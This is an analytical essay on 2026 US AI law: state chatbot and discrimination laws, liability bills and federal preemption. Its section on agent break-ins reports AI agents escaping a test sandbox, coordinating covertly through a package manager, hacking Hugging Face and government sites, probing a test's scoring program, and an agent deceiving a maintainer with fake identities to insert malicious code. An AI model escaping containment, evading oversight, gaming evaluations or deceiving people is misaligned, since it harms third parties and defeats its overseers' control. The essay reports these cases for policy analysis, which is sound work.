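New York has gone further than most states. In October 2026 Governor Kathy Hochul signed a law that bans a dozen "unsafe" features when a companion chatbot talks to someone under 18. The chatbot may not suggest that it is a real person with emotions, flatter the child or encourage secrecy. The attorney general can seek damages, and a chatbot that violates the law can be shut down. Hochul signed it during her re-election campaign, amid growing warnings about existential risk, according to an Associated Press report carried by Boston 25 News.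 Those warnings did not prevent the law, but they may not have helped it either, since child safety is popular with voters whatever they think about superintelligence.

California, New York and Illinois, the three states with frontier-AI laws, have also adopted ordinary rules. In 2025 Illinois barred companies from offering AI therapy without a licensed professional, and New York prohibited software that helps landlords coordinate rents. If frontier work used up a legislature's capacity, these states would probably do less than others on everyday harms. But they are large states with Democratic governors who favour regulation, so their record doesn't show that frontier laws encourage ordinary ones.

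### Colorado's retreat

Colorado is the clearest case of a state weakening ordinary regulation of AI. In 2024 it adopted the first broad state law on AI systems that influence important decisions about people, such as hiring, lending and housing. This was a year after the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction, when public discussion of superintelligence was already common. In 2025 the act's original sponsor tried to scale it back, but legislators could not agree on how and postponed it to June 2026. On 14 May 2026 Governor Jared Polis signed SB 26-189, which replaced the act before it took effect.

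Suppose a Denver employer's software rejects a qualified applicant because of her ethnic origin. The 2024 act would have required both the software's developer and the employer to take reasonable care to prevent such discrimination, and the employer to assess the software's impact. The replacement relies mainly on notice, so its main benefit to her is learning that software helped to make the decision. Gluck and colleagues report that consumer and labour advocates value such notices because they help people use their existing rights under civil rights law. But the applicant has to find the discrimination herself after she is rejected, whereas the 2024 act would have required companies to look for it beforehand.

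Two months before the signing, MacCleery wrote in *America's AI Governance Crisis Is a Democracy Crisis* (2026) that the duty of care, the discrimination ban and the impact assessments were lost in the rewrite. She says more than 150 industry lobbyists apparently worked to weaken the law, and quotes State Senator Julie Gonzales on "the stunning brunt of AI leverage". The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, said the replacement removes "many important safety and testing requirements", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

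Elon Musk's company xAI and the US Justice Department also put pressure on Colorado by suing over the 2024 act, and the state rewrote it before any judge had ruled. Musk has often warned that AI could endanger humanity. Critics who cited his company's lawsuit as an example of such warnings crowding out ordinary regulation would need evidence that the warnings made legislators more willing to give up the act, since any company might sue to avoid a costly law.

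Gluck and colleagues found that industry and free-market advocates said broad discrimination laws would stifle innovation and make the United States less competitive, and that opponents compared these laws to the EU's AI Act. Yet several Republican-led states copied parts of that Act, such as its list of prohibited practices, for their own government agencies. This suggests that many opponents objected mainly to new duties for private companies.

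Brennen and colleagues think President Trump's campaign against diversity programmes partly explains why states moved away from rules on algorithmic discrimination. Trump's December 2025 order against state AI laws also listed child safety among the subjects the federal government should leave to the states, and state legislators were very active on it in 2026. Brennen cautions that child safety would probably have attracted attention without the order.

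None of these explanations depends on seeing AI as a species. Colorado also has no frontier-AI law, so no such law replaced its discrimination act. Epstein Becker Green's *AI Legislation 2026 Legislative Wrap-Up* (2026) notes that some new state laws impose positive duties to prevent discrimination. The broad approach that Colorado pioneered has nearly disappeared, but states still regulate particular uses.

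### Utah's frontier bill

In Utah, political opposition stopped a bill on frontier AI. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative who had worked in sales at Google, proposed the AI Transparency Act (HB 286) in 2026. Like SB 53, it covered developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations and put the heaviest duties on those earning at least $500 million a year. They would have had to publish a safety plan and report incidents to a state office within 15 days, and whistleblowers would have gained a right to sue.

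HB 286 also contained a consumer rule that would have required large developers to publish a child-protection plan for any chatbot that had at least a million monthly users and that children could foreseeably access. Fiefia could address both subjects in one bill because the same companies make the most capable models and many of the most popular chatbots.

HB 286 passed a House committee with no votes against it. On 12 February the White House wrote to the Republican leader of the Utah Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable". The bill then died in the Senate. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) says the administration helped to stop it. That is likely given the timing and Republican control of the state, though senators may have had their own doubts.

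Within a few months, the Trump administration opposed a frontier AI bill in Utah, HB 286, and went to court over a discrimination law in Colorado. This fits a general dislike of state rules for AI companies much better than a wish to trade consumer protection for rules on catastrophe, since a government with that wish would have welcomed HB 286. The bill's failure did not help ordinary regulation in Utah, because the plan for protecting children failed with it.

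In June, Fiefia defeated a sitting state senator in the Republican primary by 69.5% to 30.5%. Voters in a local primary consider many issues, so the result is weak evidence of what they think about AI, but it suggests that a Republican legislator can defy the White House on AI and still win a primary.

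## The 2026 agent break-ins: rogue AI or faulty product?

The break-in at Hugging Face became public a few weeks after Fiefia won his primary in Utah. OpenAI could describe the break-in as the work of an AI acting on its own, or as a test that the company had failed to control, so the case is directly relevant to the blame channel.

### What happened

According to Tech Policy Press' *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026), Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July 2026, without yet knowing who was behind it, and OpenAI accepted responsibility five days later. OpenAI's models had got out of a sandbox (a sealed environment for testing software) and broken into several outside systems. OpenAI said it had "intentionally not enabled" safeguards during the evaluation.

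Soham Mehta, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, gave a longer history of the incident at a congressional panel in October, according to Keith (2026), in *Panel*. He said it unfolded during a training run between May and July. The agents began using a package manager, which fetches code from public libraries, as a message board. They later gained internet access and attacked Hugging Face. METR, a nonprofit that works with AI developers to study their models, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack.

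*It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026), by the law firm Dickinson Wright, lists several other cases that came to light over the following months. The flood of packages at RubyGems in May had forced the library to temporarily stop accepting new users. OpenAI's agents had also targeted the Australian government's health portal, and there were reports of attempted hacks of the US Department of Commerce and the Securities and Exchange Commission, and of more than 16,500 scans of the United Nations' website. OpenAI says it has notified "dozens of third parties". MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026) describes a milder incident, in which Anthropic's agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the State Department during tests.

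### Two descriptions of one test

The July incident can be described in two compatible ways. In one description, agents went rogue by escaping, conspiring and hacking another company. In the other, OpenAI ran a test with safeguards off, failed to contain it, and identified the agents as its own only after Hugging Face had repelled them. OpenAI has used parts of both descriptions. It attributes the Hugging Face attack to "models resorting to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks", as quoted by Dickinson Wright, and has also said that it chose to leave safeguards off.

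METR's August report mainly helps explain the agents' behaviour. It found that they seemed to be trying to understand how the test's scoring program worked, more than to steal the answers. This is useful to engineers, but OpenAI's liability depends on what its staff did. Keith says the incident raised questions about whether the company had isolated the training environment well enough, monitored the agents, and acted quickly enough once it knew. A court could answer all of these questions without settling why the agents acted as they did.

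Leaving safeguards off doesn't by itself prove that OpenAI was careless. A developer has to let a model try to hack in order to learn how well it can, much as a laboratory studying a virus has to work with live virus. But such tests need better containment than usual, and OpenAI's containment failed.

### Does "rogue" excuse the company?

Ahmed (2026) says in *‘Going rogue’* that the word "rogue" is convenient for AI companies because people who believe that agents act autonomously will hold the agents' makers less responsible. He quotes the neuroscientist Anil Seth, who said that describing AI systems this way carries a lot of risk and that the agents in a case involving Anthropic "were just doing exactly what human beings told them to do".

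Seth's explanation fits less well with the worst case that Britain's AI Security Institute found in its own tests. An agent tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project, and created fake online identities to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. People had set the agent its task, but the institute said the deception had emerged "without specific prompting". Explaining the case only by what people did would leave out the behaviour that engineers now have to prevent.

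Brookings, an American think tank, had made a more careful argument in May, before the Hugging Face attack. Its *Anthropomorphic AI terms create gaps in accountability* (2026) objects to phrases such as "AI makes a decision" because people choose a system's data, goals and thresholds, and decide how to use its output. It recommends that statutes use "ranks" or "classifies" for software and reserve "decide" for people and institutions. Suppose a program ranks a job applicant 40th and the employer interviews only the top 30. Saying that the AI rejected her hides the employer's choice of cutoff, which she may want to challenge.

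The advice is harder to apply to agents, because people do not review each output before the agent acts on it. Chris Painter, METR's president, told senators that agents do so much so quickly that detailed human supervision is often impossible, and companies rely on AI systems to monitor other AI systems (Krishnan, 2026, *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*). As far as anyone has shown, no OpenAI employee decided to enter Hugging Face's systems, but employees did decide to run the agents and how closely to watch them, and a statute can attach duties to those decisions.

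The Contrarian, an American opinion site, comes closest to applying the criticism of the species framing to the July attack. It calls superintelligent AI the ultimate "accountability sink", the writer Dan Davies's term for something that lets people pass on blame until nobody holds it. It says OpenAI presented a weapon it had built as a "mysterious creature" it had discovered, though the wording is The Contrarian's and the phrase it quotes from OpenAI is "warning shot". The Contrarian also complains that METR's staff include believers in imminent superintelligence. Such beliefs might lead investigators to focus more on the agents than on OpenAI's security, but The Contrarian doesn't identify anything METR got wrong. It concedes that the alarm has more lawmakers talking seriously about regulation.

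Kate Crawford, who studies AI at the University of Southern California, uses a similar phrase, "accountability laundering", for something different. In remarks that Ahmed quotes, she describes a shell game in which the designer, the deployer, the business client and the user could each be responsible, and everyone says it is too early to know. She doesn't list the machine among them. Dickinson Wright describes a contractual version, in which a large AI provider's updated terms make its business customers "solely responsible" for the AI's mistakes. Some banks likewise say that customers who let an AI agent into their accounts should bear the loss, according to FedScoop's *Treasury nominee noncommittal on responsibility for rogue AI agents in accounts*. These companies are shifting liability to their customers, and they can do so while treating AI as ordinary software. Chowdhury's "moral outsourcing"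 is therefore only one way to avoid blame, and probably not the most effective.

### "At the end of the day, they're a product"

On 30 September, a Senate homeland security subcommittee held a hearing called "Rogue AI: Securing the Homeland Against AI Agent Attacks". Its chairman, Josh Hawley, said about AI agents, "at the end of the day, they're a product", and that anyone who makes one recklessly should be responsible if it shuts down a bank or crashes a hospital's emergency room. He had invited Sam Altman, who declined. OpenAI said it had received the invitation only the Friday before, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026).

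Hawley also criticised executives who had warned that AI might destroy humanity. He said they wanted an antitrust exemption, permission to work together and a role in writing the rules. He complained of "all of this talk about the end of the world, but don't blame us", MeriTalk reported, but said he didn't know whether the warnings were accurate.

This is close to Osborne's complaint that companies warn of catastrophe to gain special status. But Osborne expected governments to go along with this, whereas Hawley responded to the warnings by demanding liability. Hawley has also supported frontier rules. Senator Blumenthal used the hearing to promote another of Hawley's bills, which would have the Department of Energy test advanced AI for risks including loss of control and damage to civil liberties and labour markets.

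Three of the five witnesses came from organisations that study the dangers of advanced AI. The others were Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, and an executive from the cybersecurity company Dragos. As in the hearings that Leach studied, no consumer organisation testified. *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026) reports that Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research warned that within 12 months AI models might develop a language people can't understand. The senators still spent time on product liability, and the Republican Ashley Moody raised fraud and harm to children.

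Most of the resistance to Hawley came from fellow Republicans worried about China. Rick Scott and Joni Ernst stressed that the United States had to stay competitive in AI.

### Hacking without a hacker

Ohm told the subcommittee that hacking laws can be hard to apply to agents because prosecutors may have to prove intent, a standard that legislators wrote for human offenders. The main federal statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, forbids intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation and lets victims sue if they have lost at least $5,000.

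Suppose an engineer at an AI company starts a test and goes home. Overnight, an agent finds a password on a public web page, uses it to log in to a delivery company's server and deletes some files. Repairs cost $20,000, well above the threshold for a lawsuit. But the engineer was asleep and intended no break-in. The agent got into the server, but it isn't a legal person, so nobody can sue or prosecute it. Calling the agent a tool doesn't help much either, because a burglar who uses a crowbar intends to break in, and nobody intended this break-in.

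The gap mainly affects hacking law. Dickinson Wright notes that an influential restatement of American agency law treats a computer program as an instrument of the person using it, which makes it harder for a company to claim that its agent acted on its own. Ohm thought that state tort law and the FTC's authority over unfair and deceptive practices could provide accountability in civil courts. Aaron Rieke, a former FTC official, made a similar point at the October panel that Keith covered, saying that lawyers will pursue the company rather than the model.

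The delivery company could therefore sue for negligence. But many American courts also restrict negligence claims for purely financial loss, so the company might have to persuade the judge that deleted files count as damaged property. Ohm also urged Congress to make AI developers strictly liable.

### The AI Agent Accountability Act

Hawley and the Democrat Chris Murphy announced the AI Agent Accountability Act on 1 October, the day after the hearing. It would make developers criminally and civilly liable for failing to set reasonable safeguards against hacking when they knew, or had reason to know, that their agent could hack. It would also apply the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act to operators (the people or companies that run agents) and let federal and state attorneys general sue to stop violations, according to MeriTalk.

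In the example, the delivery company would no longer need to show that anyone wanted the break-in. It could argue that the developer had reason to know what its agent could do and failed to take reasonable safeguards when it left the agent connected to the internet overnight with nobody watching. The standard is closer to negligence than to the strict liability Ohm recommended, so a developer that had taken sensible precautions could still avoid liability.

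OpenAI would have struggled to deny knowledge in a case like the July attack, since it had been testing the models and described the incident as involving state-of-the-art cyber capabilities, so the argument would have been about containment. However, the Constitution forbids retroactive criminal laws, so the bill's criminal penalties could not apply to the July attack even if Congress passed the bill.

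The rule for operators is less clear. According to MeriTalk, it covers those who knowingly run an agent "that recklessly causes" hacking damage. This is the kind of wording Brookings warned about, because taken literally it makes liability depend on whether the software was reckless. MeriTalk also quotes a newspaper article from before the hearing, in which Hawley proposed making users liable for deploying agents "in a reckless way". That wording is better because a judge can assess whether the user knew about the risk and ignored it.

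Murphy said the bill would make the heads of large AI companies develop responsibly or "face prison time". Critics can reasonably object to the threat of prison, because a developer that merely had reason to know of a danger has been careless, and criminal law usually requires a more blameworthy state of mind. Speakers at the October panel warned against automatically attributing criminal intent to a developer whose agent broke the law, though some criminal statutes require only recklessness.

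RedState's *Chinese Hackers Pose As Former White House Official to Target AI Experts* (2026), from a conservative opinion site, objects to the whole idea. It compares the bill to making carmakers pay when a robber escapes in one of their cars, and says the blame belongs to the people who commit the crime. The comparison works when a criminal directs an agent, but no criminal directed the Hugging Face attack. RedState uses the idea of AI as a tool to protect AI companies, as From the New World did with its comparison to motors. This defence becomes weaker the more an agent acts by itself, because there is no user to blame and the developer is the obvious defendant.

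### The CLAIM Act and older proposals

On 7 October Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). The bill could help victims such as Hugging Face, which had not bought the system that attacked it. The same day, Maria Cantwell, the top Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, published a framework for "catastrophic" AI risks (Grande, 2026, *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*). Neither proposal prevented the other's release, although drafts take up far less of Congress's time than votes.

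Members of Congress had proposed product liability for AI and rules for AI agents before Hugging Face discovered the attack. In September 2025, Hawley and the Democrat Dick Durbin introduced the AI LEAD Act, which would classify AI systems as products and allow product liability claims against their makers, according to Senator Hawley's office (*Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*). In June 2026, Senator Warner's office (2026) outlined a bill that would require AI agents to act in the user's best interest and create an FTC registry of trusted agents.

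The break-ins made these efforts more urgent and shifted their focus to hacking. The AI LEAD Act would cover harm from AI systems in general, including a chatbot that injures a child, while the Hawley–Murphy bill covers only hacking. Congress has not passed either bill yet. If it passed the narrower one and then lost interest in the broader one, alarm about agents would have crowded out some ordinary regulation.

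Alarm also led Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, to introduce the AI Kill Switch Act days after OpenAI's disclosure. The bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order companies to take emergency action against AI systems that could cause catastrophic harm, according to Lieu's office in *House Lawmakers Introduce Bipartisan AI Kill Switch Bill*.

### Investigators and lawsuits under existing law

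Authorities and campaigners have acted without waiting for Congress. An FTC official confirmed to Reuters on 30 September that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers. Axios reported that the inquiry had begun before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident, so a consumer authority was already investigating companies whose leaders warn of catastrophe.

Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, has sued OpenAI and Altman personally over what he calls a "reckless, unacceptably risky product". Dickinson Wright reports that he wants a court to stop OpenAI from advertising ChatGPT as safe, giving it false human attributes and offering it to minors in Florida. He also wants to stop OpenAI from developing new models without safety guardrails approved by a third party. The lawsuit combines ordinary consumer-protection demands with this last one, which could come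 from a frontier-AI law.

Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology, a nonprofit, has sued OpenAI under California's computer fraud and unfair competition laws. It says the company can't escape the consequences by claiming that "an AI did it". A California law, AB 316, already bars that defence, and OpenAI doesn't appear to be relying on it. The company has responded to the lawsuit by defending its own conduct, as an ordinary manufacturer would, pointing to the technical report it published, its decision to slow development and a model it held back for failing to meet its safety standards.

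### The accord and the case for lawsuits

The day before the Senate hearing, President Trump met AI executives at the White House, where they signed the White House Accord on Superintelligence Joint Commitment on Frontier SI Responsibilities. It says every company is responsible for developing its technology safely and sets out layers of internal controls and audits. Trump called it "morally binding". Krishnan reports that Blumenthal replied that companies could choose to stop being morally bound.

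The accord could still matter in court. A company that follows it might cite it as evidence of reasonable care. If a company advertises that it follows the accord but doesn't, the FTC might treat the advertisement as deceptive. But the accord's promises are so general that it would be hard to prove a company broke one, and a victim can't sue on that basis alone.

| Measure | Legal force | Latest known status |
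|---|---|---|
| AI Agent Accountability Act | Binding if Congress passes it | Announced 1 October; still pending on 9 November |
| CLAIM Act | Binding if Congress passes it | Draft released 7 October |
| FTC inquiry | Could lead to enforcement under existing law | Confirmed 30 September |
| White House accord | Voluntary | Signed 29 September; a government task force is working on recommendations |

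The Trump administration says it wants liability to keep AI safe. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told a House committee in September that the best guarantee of safety was to hold AI's creators liable for what they build, according to FedScoop. He also told AI companies, which had been warning of disaster, "We cannot absolve you of responsibility" (Pringle, 2026, *If AI is going to destroy humanity*). In October, Jay Clayton, who heads the administration's new Super Intelligence Force, said of AI products that hack websites, "If your product does that, you are responsible."

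Grand language about AI doesn't necessarily lead officials to accept the autonomy defence. Trump has ordered federal agencies to call AI "super intelligence" in official documents, a grander name than most governments use. Yet Clayton, the official in charge of the subject, still calls an AI system a product and holds its maker responsible.

The administration prefers lawsuits to new rules, but experts say American law may not cover rogue agents (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*). Trump has repeatedly rejected more AI regulation, and Hawley put himself at odds with the White House by proposing to clarify liability. In November, Senator Ruben Gallego asked Rebekah Jurata, a Treasury nominee, who should be responsible if a rogue agent makes an unauthorised transfer from a customer's bank account. She declined to take a position, citing "a lot of unanswered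 questions".

### Liability bills and an unenforceable promise

Critics of the species framing predicted that talk of dangerous, autonomous AI would lead officials to stop treating developers as vendors. After the summer of 2026 such talk was widespread in Washington, and senators, a state attorney general and two senior members of the administration responded by saying that developers should pay for what their products do. This is good evidence against the blame channel in public positions, but weaker evidence about law, because none of the new proposals has passed.

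The accord only partly supports the critics. The companies signed an unenforceable promise at a moment of great alarm, and a critic could say that fear of superintelligence got them a friendly White House meeting where a carmaker might have faced a recall. But the accord includes promises about frontier risks, which should at least have been binding if fear had displaced consumer law in favour of frontier-AI law. Trump said he rejected regulation because it could hinder American technology, which explains why neither kind of rule has advanced in Washington.

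In mid-November, Cantwell and the Republican Mike Rounds wrote to Clayton to demand strong security standards for autonomous agents, according to *US senators warn White House that AI-enabled cyber threats are outpacing defences* (2026). Clayton has said his task force is considering mandatory incident reporting, and its recommendations are due around 1 February 2027. The Hawley–Murphy bill will lapse before then, when this Congress ends on 3 January, unless both chambers pass it first.

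## Bills in Congress: would frontier-safety law displace state consumer law?

The liability bills that followed the break-ins would add to state law. Other federal proposals would override some of it, and a few would impose duties on frontier developers in exchange. Critics fear this kind of exchange from the bargain channel. The 2025 and 2026 proposals differ widely in which state laws they would override and in their sponsors' stated reasons.

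### Ceilings, floors and savings clauses

Under the US Constitution, a valid federal law overrides a state law that conflicts with it. Congress can preempt state law expressly, by describing the state rules it forbids. Judges can also find that Congress has preempted it implicitly, for example when a company cannot obey both laws at once. Many preemptive statutes contain savings clauses, which list kinds of state law that remain valid.

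Preemption can set a ceiling or a floor. Suppose a federal law gives AI developers 72 hours to report a serious incident, while one state demands a report within 24 hours and another allows 15 days. Under a ceiling, neither state can enforce its own deadline. Under a floor, the 24-hour rule stands because it is stricter than the federal one, but the federal deadline replaces the 15-day rule.

A proposal supports the critics' view if it would stop states from having stricter consumer or liability laws than the federal standard, and its sponsors justify this by saying that AI is special. A proposal that limited only state frontier-AI laws in this way would not crowd out ordinary regulation.

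### Preemption with nothing in return

In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. President Trump then tried to limit those laws without Congress. That November, according to *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* (Jung, 2026), he declared that the United States "MUST have one Federal Standard" in place of 50 state regimes. His executive order of 11 December told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. It also denied some federal broadband money to states whose AI laws the administration considered "onerous".

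An executive order cannot repeal a state law, as Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) pointed out at the time. But it can make a law harder for a state to keep, and Colorado rewrote its discrimination act after the Justice Department joined the opposition to it.

The White House followed in March 2026 with a legislative framework that asked Congress to preempt state laws on AI developers' liability, protect developers from lawsuits and avoid creating a new rulemaking agency, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump AI Framework Would Preempt State Laws* (2026). Of the federal proposals, this one threatens ordinary law most directly. It could displace California's AB 316, a law on developers' liability that bars the autonomy defence. Claims like Megan Garcia's might also be at risk, depending on how Congress worded the protection from lawsuits.

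Trump's main stated reason for both measures was the burden of differing state laws. Industry also welcomed the framework as a way to keep America ahead in AI. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group, estimates that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. But Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that about $561 billion of this, or 94%, is extra tax revenue that the group expects from faster adoption of AI. Most of the estimate therefore depends on the group's own assumptions about adoption, and very little of it is money saved on paperwork. The number of state laws also overstates the burden, since MultiState's count showed that most of them place no duties on private companies.

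State laws still burden some companies. Matt Schruers, who heads CCIA, gave the example of states that require websites to verify users' ages while restricting the personal data they may collect to do it. He warned that small businesses might withdraw from states where compliance is too difficult (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

In a proposed policy statement put out for comment on 1 July, the Federal Trade Commission argues that federal rules implicitly override state acts such as Colorado's wherever the two conflict, Broadband Breakfast reported. The argument rests on a conflict between legal rules, not on catastrophe. Colorado had already replaced its 2024 act, but the same theory could threaten similar laws elsewhere. EPIC replied that the agency has no authority to preempt state law, and no court has yet ruled on the theory.

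None of these measures required anything of frontier developers in return. They show that the administration wanted less state regulation for commercial reasons, which is evidence against the idea that it had to fear superintelligence to want this. After the summer's break-ins, the administration even began speaking more favourably of liability.

### The June draft and its three-year freeze

A bill that offers something in exchange for limiting state laws has a better chance of attracting Democrats. On 4 June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a 269-page draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. It would have frozen state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years. Large frontier developers would have had to publish plans for managing catastrophic risk, and could have faced penalties of up to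 $1 million a day. The draft would also have written the Commerce Department's AI testing centre into law, with $100 million a year.

Trahan, one of the bill's sponsors, justified it by citing threats to national security, safety and jobs, and said it would not smother innovation. Representative Erin Houchin, a Republican co-sponsor, warned that fifty different state laws could make the United States fall behind China, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*.

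Two Democrats besides Trahan backed the draft. This is some evidence that including duties on catastrophic risk can win votes for preemption, since a moratorium without such duties won only one vote in the Senate the year before. But the comparison is rough, because the moratorium was also much longer and broader.

The draft left states free to enforce laws of general application and to regulate AI after its release, but consumers would still have lost some protections. Trahan's office said the freeze would override California's AB 2013, which makes developers publish summaries of their training data, and part of SB 942, which concerns watermarks on AI-generated content, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Gebru, Bender and their colleagues had supported watermarks and asked for disclosure of training data in 2023, when they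 objected to the focus on imagined digital minds. Three years later, the draft, which was partly about catastrophe, would have suspended state rules of that kind, and critics have no better example of the bargain channel in a published federal text.

Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, a campaign group, said the draft "trades away existing and future child safety, civil rights and consumer protection laws" and gets nothing back, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. She overstates the loss, since the draft would have left most rules on the use of AI in place. She also ignores the new federal duties. Her point about future laws is stronger, because a state law requiring developers to train their chatbots not to encourage self-harm might have counted as regulating development rather than use.

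Many of those who worry most about catastrophe rejected the exchange. The head of the Alliance for Secure AI praised the draft's attention to loss of control but said states had already done far more for child safety and consumer protection. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation called preemption a "generational mistake", and his group ran advertisements against it in Massachusetts, Trahan's home state. Representative Ted Lieu, who later proposed the AI Kill Switch Act, joined other Democrats in saying the draft could not serve as a basis for productive dialogue. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) lists two trade associations among the draft's supporters, the Business Software Alliance and the Information Technology Industry Council. If fear of catastrophe made people willing to give up consumer law, these campaigners should have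 been among the first to accept the exchange.

### The Senate's unpublished draft

In September, Reuters reported that Senate negotiators were drafting a bill to impose a duty of care on developers of the most advanced models. Developers would have to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks, and the government could block the release of models it judged unsafe. The draft would also override state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026).

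The negotiators are Republican leader John Thune, Commerce Committee chair Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar. Cruz said the talks concern catastrophic risks involving biological or nuclear threats. The reported reasons for their proposal are therefore more clearly about catastrophe than those for any other, and it would reportedly override state law broadly.

If the senators mean every state law about AI, a rule to prevent a biological attack would also free companies from state rules on chatbots and hiring software. That would strongly support the critics. But "state AI laws" may be a reporter's shorthand for something narrower, and the negotiators have not published a text.

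The timing of the committee's work is less helpful to the critics, because in this instance a senator negotiating over catastrophic risk gave priority to an ordinary harm. Cruz cancelled a session for amending and voting on bills before the August recess, saying he wanted to focus on child safety legislation.

### What section 9(b) would forbid

Obernolte and Trahan split their June draft so that each part could go to the right committee. They introduced the part on frontier models on 23 July as the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from Jay Obernolte's office, the sponsors again cite catastrophic risk, American leadership and avoiding a patchwork of state rules. Houchin mentioned that week's news that an AI system had broken out of its developer's testing environment. None of the sponsors quoted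 there calls AI a new kind of being.

The new bill preempts much less than the June draft. Section 9(b) forbids states to "adopt or enforce" any requirement that imposes "new substantive obligations on artificial intelligence developers" in three areas: transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and verification concerning such risk, and incident reporting. The bill defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident.

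The savings clauses in section 9(c) let states keep general laws that do not target AI developers, as well as laws on how people and businesses use AI, including consumer protection, civil rights and privacy laws. States may also protect minors and control how their own governments buy and use AI.

The wording is somewhat ambiguous. "New" could mean that states may keep enforcing the frontier laws they already have. But "enforce" suggests that existing laws are covered too, and the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Lori Trahan's office lists California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315 as examples of laws the provision targets.

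Of the three areas, incident reporting has the least clear limits. The first two depend on the bill's definition of catastrophic risk, which covers only frontier models. But the third includes "safety or security incidents involving an AI model", without saying that the incident must be catastrophic or the model large. Suppose a state orders chatbot developers to tell its health department when an adult user attempts suicide after a long conversation. A start-up with a small model could argue that section 9(b) forbids the order, even though the federal reporting duty would not apply to it.

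A judge might well reject that argument, because the section's heading refers to frontier AI and most of its examples concern loss of control or catastrophic harm. The clause on minors would probably preserve the same reporting rule where it applies to children. Congress could remove the doubt by adding the word "catastrophic".

The June freeze would have ended after three years unless Congress renewed it, but section 9 of the FRONTIER Act, as introduced, has no expiry date. Doug Fiefia, the Utah legislator whose frontier bill failed, complained in December that "Three years is a lifetime in AI". The Act would, however, bind states on fewer subjects than the freeze would have.

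### Four state laws under the bill

The savings clauses matter only for laws that section 9(b) would otherwise forbid. A state law outside the three areas remains valid even if no savings clause covers it. Applied to the state laws that bear most directly on the crowding-out claim, the text gives these results:

| State law | Likely result | Why |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, on catastrophic risk | Mostly displaced | Its published plans and incident reports fall within section 9(b); its protection for employees who raise concerns probably does not |
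| California's SB 243, on companion chatbots | Survives | Its main safeguards do not concern catastrophic risk, and the bill also saves rules that protect minors |
| California's AB 316, on the autonomy defence | Survives | It removes a defence in court and requires no disclosure, audit or report |
| Colorado's SB 26-189, on automated decisions | Survives | Its notices concern decisions such as hiring, and the bill saves state rules on how businesses use AI |

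A company arguing that federal law would displace AB 316 would first have to show that a rule about courtroom defences is a duty concerning transparency, audits or incident reports. Only then would it matter whether AB 316 is a general law that does not target AI developers. The company could deny that it is, because AB 316 names defendants who developed AI.

As introduced, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would displace state frontier-AI law but leave most state consumer law in place, nearly the reverse of what critics feared. People worried about catastrophe would have to decide whether the federal duties are good enough to replace the state ones.

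The federal bill's requirements are stricter than SB 53's in some respects. SB 53 allows a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, whereas the federal bill counts each day of a violation separately, so a developer that ignored a duty for 30 days could owe $30 million. The bill would also require the largest developers to hire a licensed outside organisation to judge whether their safeguards are adequate. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend the development or use of a model that presented an imminent catastrophic risk. State attorneys general could choose to receive incident reports and could sue to enforce the transparency and reporting duties.

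But the officials who run the scheme could raise the thresholds for coverage but not lower them. If developers learned to build equally dangerous models with less computing power, Congress would have to pass another law to cover those models.

### Who counts as a developer?

Critics of preemption also worry about how courts would read the word "developer". In June, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states opposed the freeze in the earlier draft. They warned that the technology industry would "almost certainly weaponize such a provision in court", according to Broadband Breakfast.

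The FRONTIER Act defines a developer as anyone who builds, designs, codes, produces, trains or owns an AI model, unless the business is "solely" a deployer, meaning it only puts the model to use. A Denver employer that trains its own program to screen job applicants would therefore be a developer, even though its model is tiny compared with ChatGPT. If it failed to give a rejected applicant the notice that Colorado law requires and she complained, the employer could argue that the savings clause protects state rules for deployers but not for developers.

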